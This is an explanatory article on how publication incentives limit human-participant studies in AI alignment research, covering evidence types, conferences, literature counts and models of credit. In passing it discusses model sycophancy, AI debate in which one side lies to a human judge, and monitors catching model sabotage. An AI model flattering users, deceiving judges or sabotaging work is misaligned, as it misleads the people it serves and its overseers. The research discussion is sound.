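# How publication incentives shape the human-participant evidence produced in AI alignment research

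## What human-participant evidence is and where alignment research is published

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. It developed largely within machine learning, which builds systems by training them on data, and its researchers both design training methods and test how finished models behave. Many of their claims are about people as well as machines, such as the claim that a chatbot misleads its users or that a human overseer would catch a model's mistakes. Yet *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, reports that studies that collect data from people are rare in the published literature of those fields. Publication incentives may partly explain this. Researchers' careers depend on credit, meaning the acceptances, citations, awards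 and jobs that published work brings them, and the venues that give out credit (conferences, their separate tracks, and journals) may reward some kinds of evidence more readily than others.

### Kinds of evidence

Human-participant evidence is any finding that depends on new data from people who use an AI system, judge it, attack it or are affected by it. The most direct form is the user study, which examines what people do, believe or achieve when they interact with a system. In a human evaluation, people rate or compare a system's outputs, for example by marking which of two answers is more helpful. In red-teaming with participants, recruited people attack a system to expose its failures. Some researchers use a second model for the attacks instead.

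An uplift study is a trial, usually randomised, that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the common safety version, in which a treatment group gets AI tools and a control group gets basic internet access but no AI. Keeping AI from the control group is harder than withholding a drug in a drug trial, because participants can open a commercial chatbot at home and search engines now include AI text in their results. Safety researchers tend to use "uplift" to mean a gain in capability that may create or worsen a risk, whereas researchers on human performance use it for any gain, so the term doesn't show whether a study was looking for a danger or a benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 methods paper, proposes replacing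 the term with a description of the randomised trial that names the AI system, the outcome it is meant to affect, the population and the alternative it is compared with.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets a program compare models. People may have written the questions and the answer key, but running the benchmark on another model requires no new human input.

Researchers run user studies and uplift trials to learn about the participants. In a human evaluation, they use participants as instruments, relying on their judgments to assess a model. Red-teamers usually serve as instruments too, as do the people who provide feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique in which a model learns to produce the answers that raters prefer. Bo and colleagues remark that this technique treats the human as a "training signal".

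Researchers draw this line in different places, so two surveys of the literature can differ on how many papers involve people without either having miscounted. Bo and colleagues define human research as direct data collection from people to study how AI affects individuals and society, which leaves out most rating work. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, starts from the Common Rule, the US regulation on research ethics, and counts living individuals who provide information to researchers. That definition could include the online workers who label data, and McKee argues that it should, because research participants receive protections. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language-processing research, lists "human annotators" separately from "human subjects" in its checklist for authors.

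### An example: flattery

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that flatters its users harms them. (The field's word for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear is sycophancy.)

A benchmark for sycophancy might hold a thousand prompts in which a user voices a mistaken belief or a poor plan, each paired with a version that leaves out the user's opinion. A script counts how often the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Suppose one model does so on 40 per cent of the prompts and another on 10 per cent. The researcher can then claim that the first is more sycophantic on those prompts, and anyone can rerun the test. No users took part, so the result provides no information about them. The benchmark may also have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A model's tendency to give way on a point of geography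 may have little to do with its tendency to flatter a user by praising a hopeless business plan.

A panel of raters gets somewhat closer. The researcher shows them replies from both models and asks which is more flattering, which checks the script's measure of flattery against ordinary people's judgment. The researcher can also ask which reply they would rather receive, and they might choose the flattering one. That would support a claim about preference, but it would not settle whether flattery is harmful, because people can enjoy what harms them and a rater who spends half a minute on a stranger's quarrel has nothing at stake in it.

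Measuring harm requires studying users. A randomised user study would recruit people facing a real quarrel or decision, assign each by chance to a flattering or a plainer version of the same model, and then measure how sure they are of being right and what they do next. Chance assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them estimates the effect of the flattery. The claim would still be narrow, because one conversation is weak evidence about the effects of a year of them, and researchers would have to argue that being less willing to apologise counts as harm. Such a trial would also be impractical for ranking fifty models, which the benchmark does in an afternoon. Researchers have begun to run large experiments on sycophancy, and Bo and colleagues cite two of them.

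### Where alignment research appears

In computer science, conference papers have much of the importance that journal articles have in other fields. The most prestigious machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). McKee notes that all three regularly publish projects with human participants, and no formal rule excludes them. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), for example, lists "Human interaction in AI systems" among its topics. Authors submitting to NeurIPS choose between a main track, one for evaluations and datasets, and one for position papers, which argue for what NeurIPS (2026) describes as "a viewpoint or perspective about what should be done". Language-processing conferences such as ACL share a reviewing system, ACL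 Rolling Review, which runs in two-month cycles. Its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) promise each paper three reviews and a summary of them.

User studies are routine at the conferences on human-computer interaction, chiefly CHI (Human Factors in Computing Systems) and CSCW (Computer-Supported Cooperative Work). Two other conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), cover research on AI ethics. Interviews and work with affected communities are better established in that research, though Bo and colleagues find that the tradition developed largely in parallel to AI safety. They recruited participants mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI) because it draws a substantial technical safety community as well as ethicists.

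The journals *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accept papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) included 80 of their papers in its 2026 meeting. General-science journals such as *Science* and *Nature* have long published experiments on people and would suit a large behavioural trial. Much alignment work is also published without peer review, as preprints, posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or reports that AI companies issue alongside new models.

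### How a conference reviews a paper

The process differs in detail between conferences. The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) and the accompanying timetable lay down this sequence for 2026:

1. Authors submit an abstract by May 4 and the full paper by May 6. The paper has at most nine pages of main text, carries no names, and comes with a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and research ethics.
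2. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to match papers with people. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions the year before.
3. Between May 29 and June 25, on the timetable from NeurIPS (2026), reviewers write their reports. They grade quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).
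4. An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, reads the reports and writes an initial meta-review telling the authors which objections matter most.
5. Authors see all this on July 22 and have until July 27 to reply. They may report new results but cannot submit a revised paper. Discussion continues with them until August 3 and without them for another week.
6. The area chair writes a final meta-review recommending a decision and goes through it with a senior area chair, who discusses it with the programme chairs. Authors hear on September 24.

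In 2025 about a quarter of submissions were accepted. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment in weighing reviews "largely determines our program". The five-day limit for a first reply is harder on researchers who study human participants. Five days is often enough to run a benchmark on one more model, but rarely enough to recruit new participants, and certainly not if a committee must first approve the change.

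Researchers ordinarily use "ethics review" to mean a committee's independent approval of a study before it starts. In the United States, this committee is an institutional review board (IRB). It looks at what participants will be told beforehand, what risks they run, how they can withdraw and what happens to their data. NeurIPS requires authors whose work involves direct interaction with participants to follow their institution's review process or, if there is none, an informal equivalent such as review by peers. Some studies go ahead without approval. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a preprint whose online participants worked through material on deception and harmful actions, reports in its ethics statement that the study had no ethics approval, explicit consent procedure, content warnings or privacy notice. Other researchers may get approval but not report it. McKee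 used a language model to read conference proceedings and found that 53.6 per cent of NeurIPS papers with new human data (2021–2022) reported independent ethical review, compared with 9.9 per cent at AAAI, another large AI conference (2021–2023).

NeurIPS also runs its own ethics review, which is easy to confuse with an IRB's but takes place after the study has been run. Reviewers or area chairs can flag a submission, and specialist ethics reviewers then comment on it. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

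### The 2019 argument for social scientists

The best-known case for studying people in alignment research predates today's chatbots. Irving and Askell made it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which they wrote while working at OpenAI and published in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. They start from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers will have to learn them by asking people many questions about which actions and outcomes are better. But people have biases, lack expertise and cannot think through very long problems, so a system that learns from their answers may learn to say whatever sounds right to them, whether or not it is true. How serious this problem is depends on facts about human judgment, which Irving and Askell held that only experiments could establish.

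Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest answers will win because an opponent can expose a lie. Good judges might then reach correct answers they could never have found alone, but bad judges would reward whichever system best exploited their prejudices. Irving and Askell suspected that judges need a certain level of ability for debate to work, and said they did not know whether people have it.

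Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so the two authors proposed using two human debaters and a human judge instead. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer, has one debater lie, and tests whether honesty is the winning strategy. The lie has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge needs some facts to check. The liar's voice and timing should not reveal the lie.

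Irving and Askell had tried this in tests too informal to count as data, and they did not present them as such. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge, who could not see it, could check a single pixel from each side. The honest player usually won. They distrusted the result because a judge could catch the liar by making both players list details quickly, which is hard for a lying human but perhaps not for a machine. In another game, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the truthful side.

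They gave two reasons why machine-learning researchers could not settle the matter alone. First, they worried about human failures that might appear only in realistic discussions of contested values, and models of the time could handle only toy tasks. Second, they thought a background in machine learning did not prepare researchers to design careful experiments on people, and they admitted that they could not specify all the experiments the field needed themselves. OpenAI announced the paper in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) and said it planned to hire social scientists full time. Models can now argue fluently about almost anything, so people are mostly no longer needed to stand in for them. But the judge in the scheme is still a person, so researchers still need to know how to test human judges.

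There are four main views on why studies of people are still rare. One is that benchmarks earn more credit for less work, so ambitious researchers build benchmarks. Another is that the obstacles are practical. Recruiting participants takes time and money, and ethics review adds delay, regardless of what peer reviewers prefer. A third, more sociological view draws on Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary-work, the ways scientists draw and defend the line around their science. It holds that alignment researchers have come to see studies of people as another discipline's job. The last view is that there is less to explain than critics suppose, because benchmarks provide better evidence for many alignment questions.

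## How much of this evidence exists

The four views are all explanations of a shortage, so its size matters. Published estimates of the share of research that involves human participants range from zero to about a third, depending on the field and the method. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted and what total they divided it by.

### Broad counts

McKee's survey of conference papers, which found little reporting of ethics approval, also estimated how many papers collected new data from people. It covered 9,556 papers, 4,551 from AAAI (2021–2023) and 5,005 from NeurIPS (2021–2022). A script split the full text of each paper into 1,000-character sections, and a language model judged for each section whether the researchers had collected such data. The model then combined those judgments into one verdict per paper and flagged 838 papers, or 8.8 per cent.

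Only some of those papers are studies of people. McKee prompted the model to look for annotators and labellers as well as user studies, and mentioned "subjective evaluation" as a possible sign. A paper on image generation would therefore count if twenty people had judged which of two pictures looked sharper, and so would one for which paid crowdworkers had labelled a new dataset. Papers that only reused old human data did not count. The figure also covers every topic in AI, from vision to planning. The two conferences seem to differ a good deal. McKee reports rates of ethics reporting for each conference and a weighted average for both, and the weights imply that about 6 per cent of NeurIPS papers had new human data, against 12 per cent at AAAI.

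Hawkins and Mittelstadt had earlier searched for keywords and arrived at a somewhat lower estimate. McKee noticed that their list lacked terms such as "volunteer" and "user study". Many papers also disclosed their human data only in the methods or results, sometimes in a single sentence. Several of the counts below rely on abstracts, so they will miss papers like these.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) counted evaluations instead of papers in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They sorted safety tests into three layers, each covering more of the setting in which people use a system. In their example of misinformation, tests at the capability layer measure how often a model produces false statements. Tests at the human-interaction layer examine whether users come to believe those statements, which may depend on who the users are and how the application labels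 its output. The systemic layer covers effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in shared media.

The Google DeepMind team then listed every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included only evaluations that had been run on a generative system and had published results. In its announcement of the work, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6 per cent of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1 per cent at the human-interaction layer and 5.3 per cent at the systemic layer.

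The 9.1 per cent figure is closer to the share of user studies than to the share of all human-participant evidence. The framework classes adversarial testing as a way to measure capability even when people carry out the attacks, so a red-teaming exercise with hundreds of recruits could be counted in the 85.6 per cent. Both percentages also have a weak basis, because they come from a list of what one group of researchers happened to know.

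Several of the same researchers soon did a much better search. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of policy organisations, read companies' technical reports on their models, followed citations, and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations from January 2018 to 15 December 2023. As in the earlier list, few tests went beyond the capability layer, though these were more common for some risks, including harm to people's autonomy and harm to the economy or the environment. Both lists stop at the end of 2023, so they are now out of date.

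Even safety evaluations that involve people mostly leave out ordinary users. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), which draws on other reviews, concludes that most safety evaluations test single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Those that involve human subjects, or run over several turns, tend to be red-teaming campaigns or automated attacks, both of which assume that the user means harm.

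### Explainable AI, the best-counted case

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. One common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. Because explanations are supposed to help people understand, one might expect researchers to test them on people routinely. Several teams have counted how often researchers do this.

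*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports two searches of Scopus, a large database of publications, that the team spent three months refining with a professional librarian. The first looked for titles and abstracts with "XAI", or with words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". It found 18,254 papers. The second kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or a similar word just before a term such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

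The team read those 253 papers. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one. Some of the 109 described their method as explainable by design and therefore not needing testing, while others compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier. The paper's title is based on the proportion with a human evaluation, which was 128 of 18,254, or 0.7 per cent.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that featured user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues had found. They criticised the quality of the studies, most of which were hard to reproduce and lacked a baseline for comparison.

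The two results are compatible. The second search in Suh and colleagues did not include the terms "user study" or "participant", so it would have missed an abstract with the sentence "we ran a user study with 200 participants" unless the abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. It would also have missed a paper that mentioned its participants only in the methods section. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that this search rejected, so their percentage rests on the assumption that none of those papers tested anything on people.

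Other reviews make that assumption hard to believe. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers saliency maps alone and found 68 user studies in 52 publications, equal to two-fifths of the total that Suh and colleagues reported for the whole field.

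The choice of denominator matters as much. Suh and colleagues wanted to know what share of papers claiming to explain AI to humans had tested that claim, but they divided by all the papers that matched their keywords. Some of those papers use explanation tools for scientific discovery, where an expert can check the discovered principle directly and a user study would add little. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this and believe such papers are a small minority. Pičulin and colleagues have no denominator because they were assessing user studies and so gathered papers that contained them. Their collection of 607 papers shows that user studies are not vanishingly rare, but not what share of all relevant papers include one.

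Reviews that report a share give widely different figures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) searched two databases by keyword and kept only empirical end-user studies that fitted its aims. Suh and colleagues also cite three earlier reviews, by Miller and colleagues, Wells and Bednarz, and Nauta and colleagues, which each examined a much smaller set of papers.

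| Review | Papers at the start | Papers with tests on people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus | 128 | 0.7% |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* | 2,896 from Scopus and Web of Science | 58 | 2% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 60 | 20% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on explainable reinforcement learning | 8 | 32% |
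| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop | 0 | 0% |

Apart from Miller's small, early sample, the shares are lowest where researchers relied on a broad database search. Such a search tends to understate the share in two ways. It misses human studies that use unexpected words, which makes the numerator too small, and it includes papers with nothing to test on people, which makes the denominator too large.

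Even so, human testing is uncommon in explainable AI. If all 607 papers in Pičulin and colleagues' collection belonged among the 18,254, the share would still be only 3.3 per cent. Suh and colleagues note that even if their figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7 per cent. Nauta and colleagues' estimate is higher, but they still found no evaluation with users in four papers out of five. The share of papers that test with people is therefore low, but uncertain by a factor of almost thirty.

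### Alignment and language-model safety

No good count of this evidence exists for alignment alone. The nearest is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026), which examined how far AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities and also recorded the papers' research methods. It covered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences (2020–2025), four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model sorted every paper by its main topic, and a related model then coded the likely safety and ethics papers in more detail. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

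Human studies appeared in 1.1 per cent of the safety papers (about 24 papers in six years) and 10.5 per cent of the ethics papers. Automated metrics appeared in 93.8 per cent of the safety papers and 68.5 per cent of the ethics papers.

The 1.1 per cent figure probably underestimates the share of safety papers that collect any data from people. The models labelled papers from their abstracts alone, so the figures describe, in Silva and Oduro's words, "what each field chooses to put forward". A paper on a new training method whose authors had forty people rate the results might well leave that out of its abstract. The coding scheme had a separate label for human evaluation, but the published breakdown doesn't give its share. Silva and Oduro checked much of the coding against a second model and, where the two disagreed, against human judgment. Those checks covered the labels for topic, harm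 and race, but not method.

The share also depends on which venues the corpus covers. The corpus excludes journals, workshops and datasets and benchmarks tracks, as well as CHI and CSCW, the main conferences on human-computer interaction. A researcher who studied how far people rely on a chatbot's advice might well submit to CHI, and the paper would then be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. A low share at machine-learning conferences could therefore mean that few people do such studies or that they publish them elsewhere. The difference matters for an argument about publication incentives, but counting papers at these venues alone can't show which is true.

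Some safety papers may not have needed to test anything on people. Silva and Oduro define safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. More than a third of their safety papers (761) are on interpretability, which in this classification mostly means research into how models work inside. Many of these papers make no claim about users. But even if all 761 were left out and all 24 or so human studies were among the remaining papers, the share of papers with human studies would rise only to 1.7 per cent.

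The tenfold gap between safety and ethics in the share of papers with human studies depends heavily on the denominator. Only 246 of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 3,286 of the ethics abstracts. If every human study in both fields came from a paper that mentions such harm, the share among those papers would be about 10 per cent for safety and 13.5 per cent for ethics, and most of the gap would disappear. These are upper limits, since some of the human studies probably come from other papers. Mentioning harm is also a poor stand-in for making a claim about people, because a paper can claim that human overseers would catch a model's mistakes without mentioning harm to anyone. Still, the calculation shows that most of the gap could reflect what the two fields write about rather than how willing they are to test their claims.

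Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences over the same six years, using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and explainability. Silva and Oduro matched papers across the two datasets. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27.3 per cent as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed on 81.1 per cent of the ethics papers. A percentage "of safety papers" can therefore refer to either of two largely different sets, and the broader set includes explainable AI, where the rate of human testing is also disputed.

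Reviews closer to alignment in the narrow sense cover few papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) fully coded 85 of the 172 papers that had passed an earlier screening, and concluded that the field so far consists largely of methods and proposals for how to think about the problem. This is consistent with a shortage of human-participant studies but does not measure it, since a paper that introduces a method may or may not test it on people.

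### Signs of a rise

Human studies of AI seem to be growing in number. In explainable AI, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* counts 6 papers from 2018, 19 from 2019, 46 from 2020, 84 from 2021 and 60 from 2022 up to July. Most of the publications on saliency maps came out after 2020. In safety and ethics, Bo and colleagues describe a "recent uptick" in research on harms that arise as people interact with AI, including large experiments on emotional reliance and on flattery. They add that randomised trials are becoming more common but remain rare because of their cost. The studies they cite date from 2025 and 2026, too late to appear in either of the Google DeepMind lists.

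People who follow the field could notice more human studies even if researchers' habits hadn't changed, because the total number of safety papers has grown. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If exactly 1.1 per cent of them had contained human studies every year, the yearly number would have risen from roughly none to about 14. Silva and Oduro give only one figure for the whole period, so it's unclear whether the share of papers with human studies changed.

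The new studies also differ in purpose. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the review of saliency maps, found that the user study was the main contribution in 48.1 per cent of publications. In the rest, it was an addition used to evaluate a technical invention. A field could double its count of user studies by adding a small test to papers it would have published anyway, but it would learn much less about people than from the same number of studies designed to investigate them.

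### What a sound count would need

A better count would start from claims about people. Researchers would define alignment in advance and draw a random sample of papers that fit the definition. Preferably, they would use both a narrow and a broad definition so that readers could see how much the count depended on the choice. The sample would have to include journals, preprints and human-computer interaction conferences as well as machine-learning conferences. Researchers would need to count company reports separately.

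The researchers would then read each paper in full and list its claims about people, including unstated ones that its conclusion depends on. For example, "Users will find these explanations helpful" and "A human reviewer could use this monitor to catch sabotage" are claims about people, while "This attack gets past the filter on 60 per cent of prompts" is a claim about a model. The researchers would exclude papers with no claims about people from the denominator.

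For each remaining claim, the researchers would record what supports it: new data from people, earlier human studies that the paper cites, simulated participants (language models prompted to stand in for people), an automated score, or nothing. Suh and colleagues leave open whether a paper deserves credit for building on work that others have tested with people. Recording those earlier studies as a separate category seems best, because repeating a trial every time someone used a well-tested method would be wasteful. The type of evidence should match the claim, so ratings alone would not count as support for a claim about harm.

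Two people should code each paper independently and recheck a sample of the papers in which they found no human data, since those are the cases that keyword searches miss. This is feasible, because 300 papers that make claims about people would be enough to estimate a true share of 10 per cent to within about three and a half percentage points.

Such a count would also help decide between the explanations. If benchmarks are the better evidence for most alignment questions, most papers should make no claims about people, and the few that do should usually back them with human data. If credit, cost or disciplinary boundaries are keeping researchers from collecting human data, many claims about people should have only automated scores or no evidence to support them.

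## The view that benchmarks earn more credit for less work

The simplest explanation for the shortage of human-participant studies is that they bring researchers less credit for the work involved than benchmarks do. This explanation can hold even if no one in alignment research dislikes user studies or doubts their value. Researchers need publications, and a benchmark leads to one sooner than a user study does, so over many careers the literature fills up with benchmarks.

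### The argument

Careers in machine learning depend on credit, much of which comes from a few conferences. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, describe a cycle in which researchers often need frequent papers at top venues to win and keep funding, which pushes up submissions. Most major AI conferences had passed 10,000 submissions by 2025, and ICLR's grew by 59.8 per cent that year. Some of this growth comes from people entering the field, so it is a poor measure of the pressure on any one researcher.

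Researchers earn this credit paper by paper. A NeurIPS acceptance takes up one line on a CV whether the work took four months or fourteen. Spending longer on a paper earns more credit only if it makes the paper more likely to be accepted or more widely noticed.

A researcher can build a benchmark for sycophancy by collecting prompts, fixing a scoring rule and running a script on the available models, without waiting for participants. Reviewers know the format, and if they ask for results on one more model, the researcher can often supply them within the few days allowed for a reply. After publication, anyone who tests a new model on the benchmark will probably cite it. A randomised trial of flattery takes longer and produces a finding, which other researchers may cite but can't run on their own models.

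Researchers therefore shift towards benchmarks even if reviewers are fair to human studies. A doctoral student who would rather run a human trial may still build a benchmark, because the student will be applying for jobs in two years and the trial may still be under review then.

### A simple model

The incentive can be written as a rate:

credit rate = (chance of acceptance × value of the paper) ÷ months of work

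An ordinary conference paper has a value of 1 in the table below. The figures are illustrative, except for the 25 per cent chance of acceptance, which is close to the NeurIPS rate in 2025. The last column is for a researcher who works on one project at a time for five years and submits each paper once.

| Project | Chance of acceptance | Value | Months of work | Credit per month | Chance of no acceptance in five years |
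|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark paper | 25% | 1 | 4 | 0.0625 | 1% |
| User study at a conference | 25% | 1 | 10 | 0.025 | 18% |
| User study in a general-science journal | 6% | 10 | 12 | 0.05 | 73% |

Reviewers in this example treat the benchmark and the conference user study alike, yet the benchmark earns credit 2.5 times as fast. To close the gap, conferences would have to accept 62.5 per cent of user studies, or hiring committees would have to count each accepted study as two and a half papers.

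Publishing in a more prestigious venue can make up much of the difference. A journal such as *Science* or *Nature* accepts few papers, but if one article there is worth ten conference papers, aiming for it yields 0.05 units a month, twice the rate of the conference user study. With a 7.5 per cent chance of acceptance, it would match the benchmark. But averages matter less to someone who needs a job soon, because nearly three-quarters of researchers who spent five years on such articles would have nothing accepted. The strategy therefore suits people who already have secure posts or who can run other projects alongside it.

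Some of the assumptions exaggerate the gap. Authors usually send a rejected paper to another venue instead of abandoning it. If they resubmit until a venue accepts the paper, with a 25 per cent chance of acceptance each time and one month's work per resubmission, the benchmark takes seven months on average and the user study thirteen. This reduces the gap from 2.5-fold to a little under twofold. Researchers can also do other work while they wait for approval or for participants to return. If that waiting takes up three of the user study's ten months, the gap in the original example falls to 1.75-fold.

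The same formula applies to a researcher deciding whether to add a test on people to a planned paper about a new training method. With automated scores alone, the paper might take four months and have a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. A proper user study that added two months would be worthwhile in career terms only if it raised that chance to 37.5 per cent or raised the paper's value by half. A quick test that added two weeks would need to raise the chance only to about 28 per cent. Small tests attached to technical papers are therefore the easiest kind of human-participant evidence to justify on career grounds. Bo and colleagues call the worst of them "human-washing", meaning the superficial use of participants to make a study look better grounded than it is.

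*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar payoff in a theoretical model of AI publishing. The payoff is the chance of acceptance times its benefit, minus the cost of the research. Subtracting the cost suits a researcher deciding whether one project is worth doing at all, but dividing by months is a better fit for someone who will start another project as soon as this one ends.

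In Liu and colleagues' model, authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work, while reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging by surface signs of quality. When work designed for acceptance becomes easier to produce, submissions rise, busy reviewers check less, and fewer of them read closely enough to appreciate exploratory work. Under some conditions, authors keep writing for acceptance and reviewers keep judging by surface signs, because neither group gains by changing alone. Reviewers do face pressure, with ICLR's 2026 meeting receiving 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews. But Liu and colleagues chose their numerical inputs for illustration, and their division between kinds of work doesn't match the one between benchmarks and user studies, since a benchmark can be exploratory and a user study can be routine.

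Their concern about automation does apply here. AI systems can now write much of the code and text for a benchmark paper, but recruiting and observing participants takes as long as ever. If automation cut the benchmark from four months to two and the user study from ten to eight, the user study would take four times as long as the benchmark, up from 2.5 times.

### Credit as something to reinvest

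Sociologists of science have long described scientists as investing in their reputations much as firms invest capital. The best-known version of this idea is in *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Woolgar's study of daily work in a biology laboratory. In their cycle of credit, a scientist turns money into staff and equipment, which produce data. The data support arguments, the arguments go into publications, and the publications bring recognition, which helps the scientist raise more money. Latour and Woolgar distinguish the reward for past work from credibility, the ability to carry on doing science. They compare a CV to a balance sheet of a scientist's investments so far.

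On this account, scientists want to speed up the whole cycle, and prizes and citations matter mainly because they help to do that. The scientists in the laboratory had little idea how often they were cited. They could tell that their work had succeeded when they got phone calls, had abstracts accepted and were offered better posts. Latour and Woolgar insisted that they were making no claim about motives, since a scientist who cares only about curing disease still needs money, data and publications to continue. The same is true of an alignment researcher who cares only about preventing a catastrophe.

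A benchmark speeds up the cycle at two points. It shortens the time between getting funding and having data, and it gives other researchers something they need for their own work. Somatostatin, a hormone discussed in *Laboratory Life*, was useful to other researchers in a similar way. It suppresses glucagon, another hormone, whose effects had been obscuring those of insulin in diabetic patients. Diabetes researchers adopted somatostatin at once. According to Latour and Woolgar, they valued it because it let them produce new findings, and any recognition they gave its discoverers was secondary.

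Hessels, Franssen and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in Valuation*, compared four successful research groups, one each in the social sciences, humanities, geosciences and mathematics, and interviewed about ten researchers for each. All four groups accumulated credibility in a cycle, but the speed of the cycle and the activities that earned recognition varied. The social scientists often used large international datasets that other people had collected, so researchers can save time by reusing data even in a field devoted to studying people. Alignment researchers do something similar when they score models on an existing benchmark, but the social scientists' datasets contain information about people.

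### Rewarding what committees can measure

Economists have a related theory of why effort moves towards what an employer can measure. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of multitask incentives, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Stronger rewards for a well-measured task draw effort away from the rest, provided that more time on one task leaves less for the others. The standard example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity or good behaviour. An employer who values both kinds of work may do better by weakening the reward for the measurable one.

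Liu and colleagues apply the theory to research, where a committee can count acceptances much more easily than it can judge what a paper taught the field. In alignment, the neglected task would be finding out whether claims about users or overseers are true. The theory implies that a prize for the best benchmark would make things worse for user studies, even if it took nothing from them directly. Committees could instead give publication counts less weight, or find a way to recognise good human studies without counting them.

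### Selection without strategy

Both theories still suppose that someone responds to a reward, if only by noticing which projects go well. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that methods can deteriorate even if no scientist does. They simulated a population of honest laboratories whose methods spread according to how much each laboratory published. In the basic version, without replication, the simulation runs as follows:

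1. Each of 100 laboratories starts with 80 per cent power, meaning that it detects a true effect four times out of five. It also starts with an effort of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100.
2. In each round, a laboratory begins a new study with a probability of 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort). This is about 0.63 at an effort of 75 and 1 at an effort of 1, so careful laboratories start fewer studies.
3. One hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one at a rate of power ÷ (1 + (1 − power) × effort), which is 5 per cent at an effort of 75 and 67 per cent at an effort of 1.
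4. Laboratories publish all their positive results and none of their negative ones. Every publication earns one point.
5. At the end of the round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes.

Under these formulas, a laboratory publishes more when it puts in less effort. With an effort of 75, it gets positive results from 12.5 per cent of its studies and publishes about 0.08 papers a round. With an effort of 1, it gets positive results from 68 per cent of its studies and publishes 0.68 papers, almost nine times as many, although 88 per cent of them are false. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and false findings increased. They then added replication, with a penalty of 100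 points for a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still ended up near its minimum.

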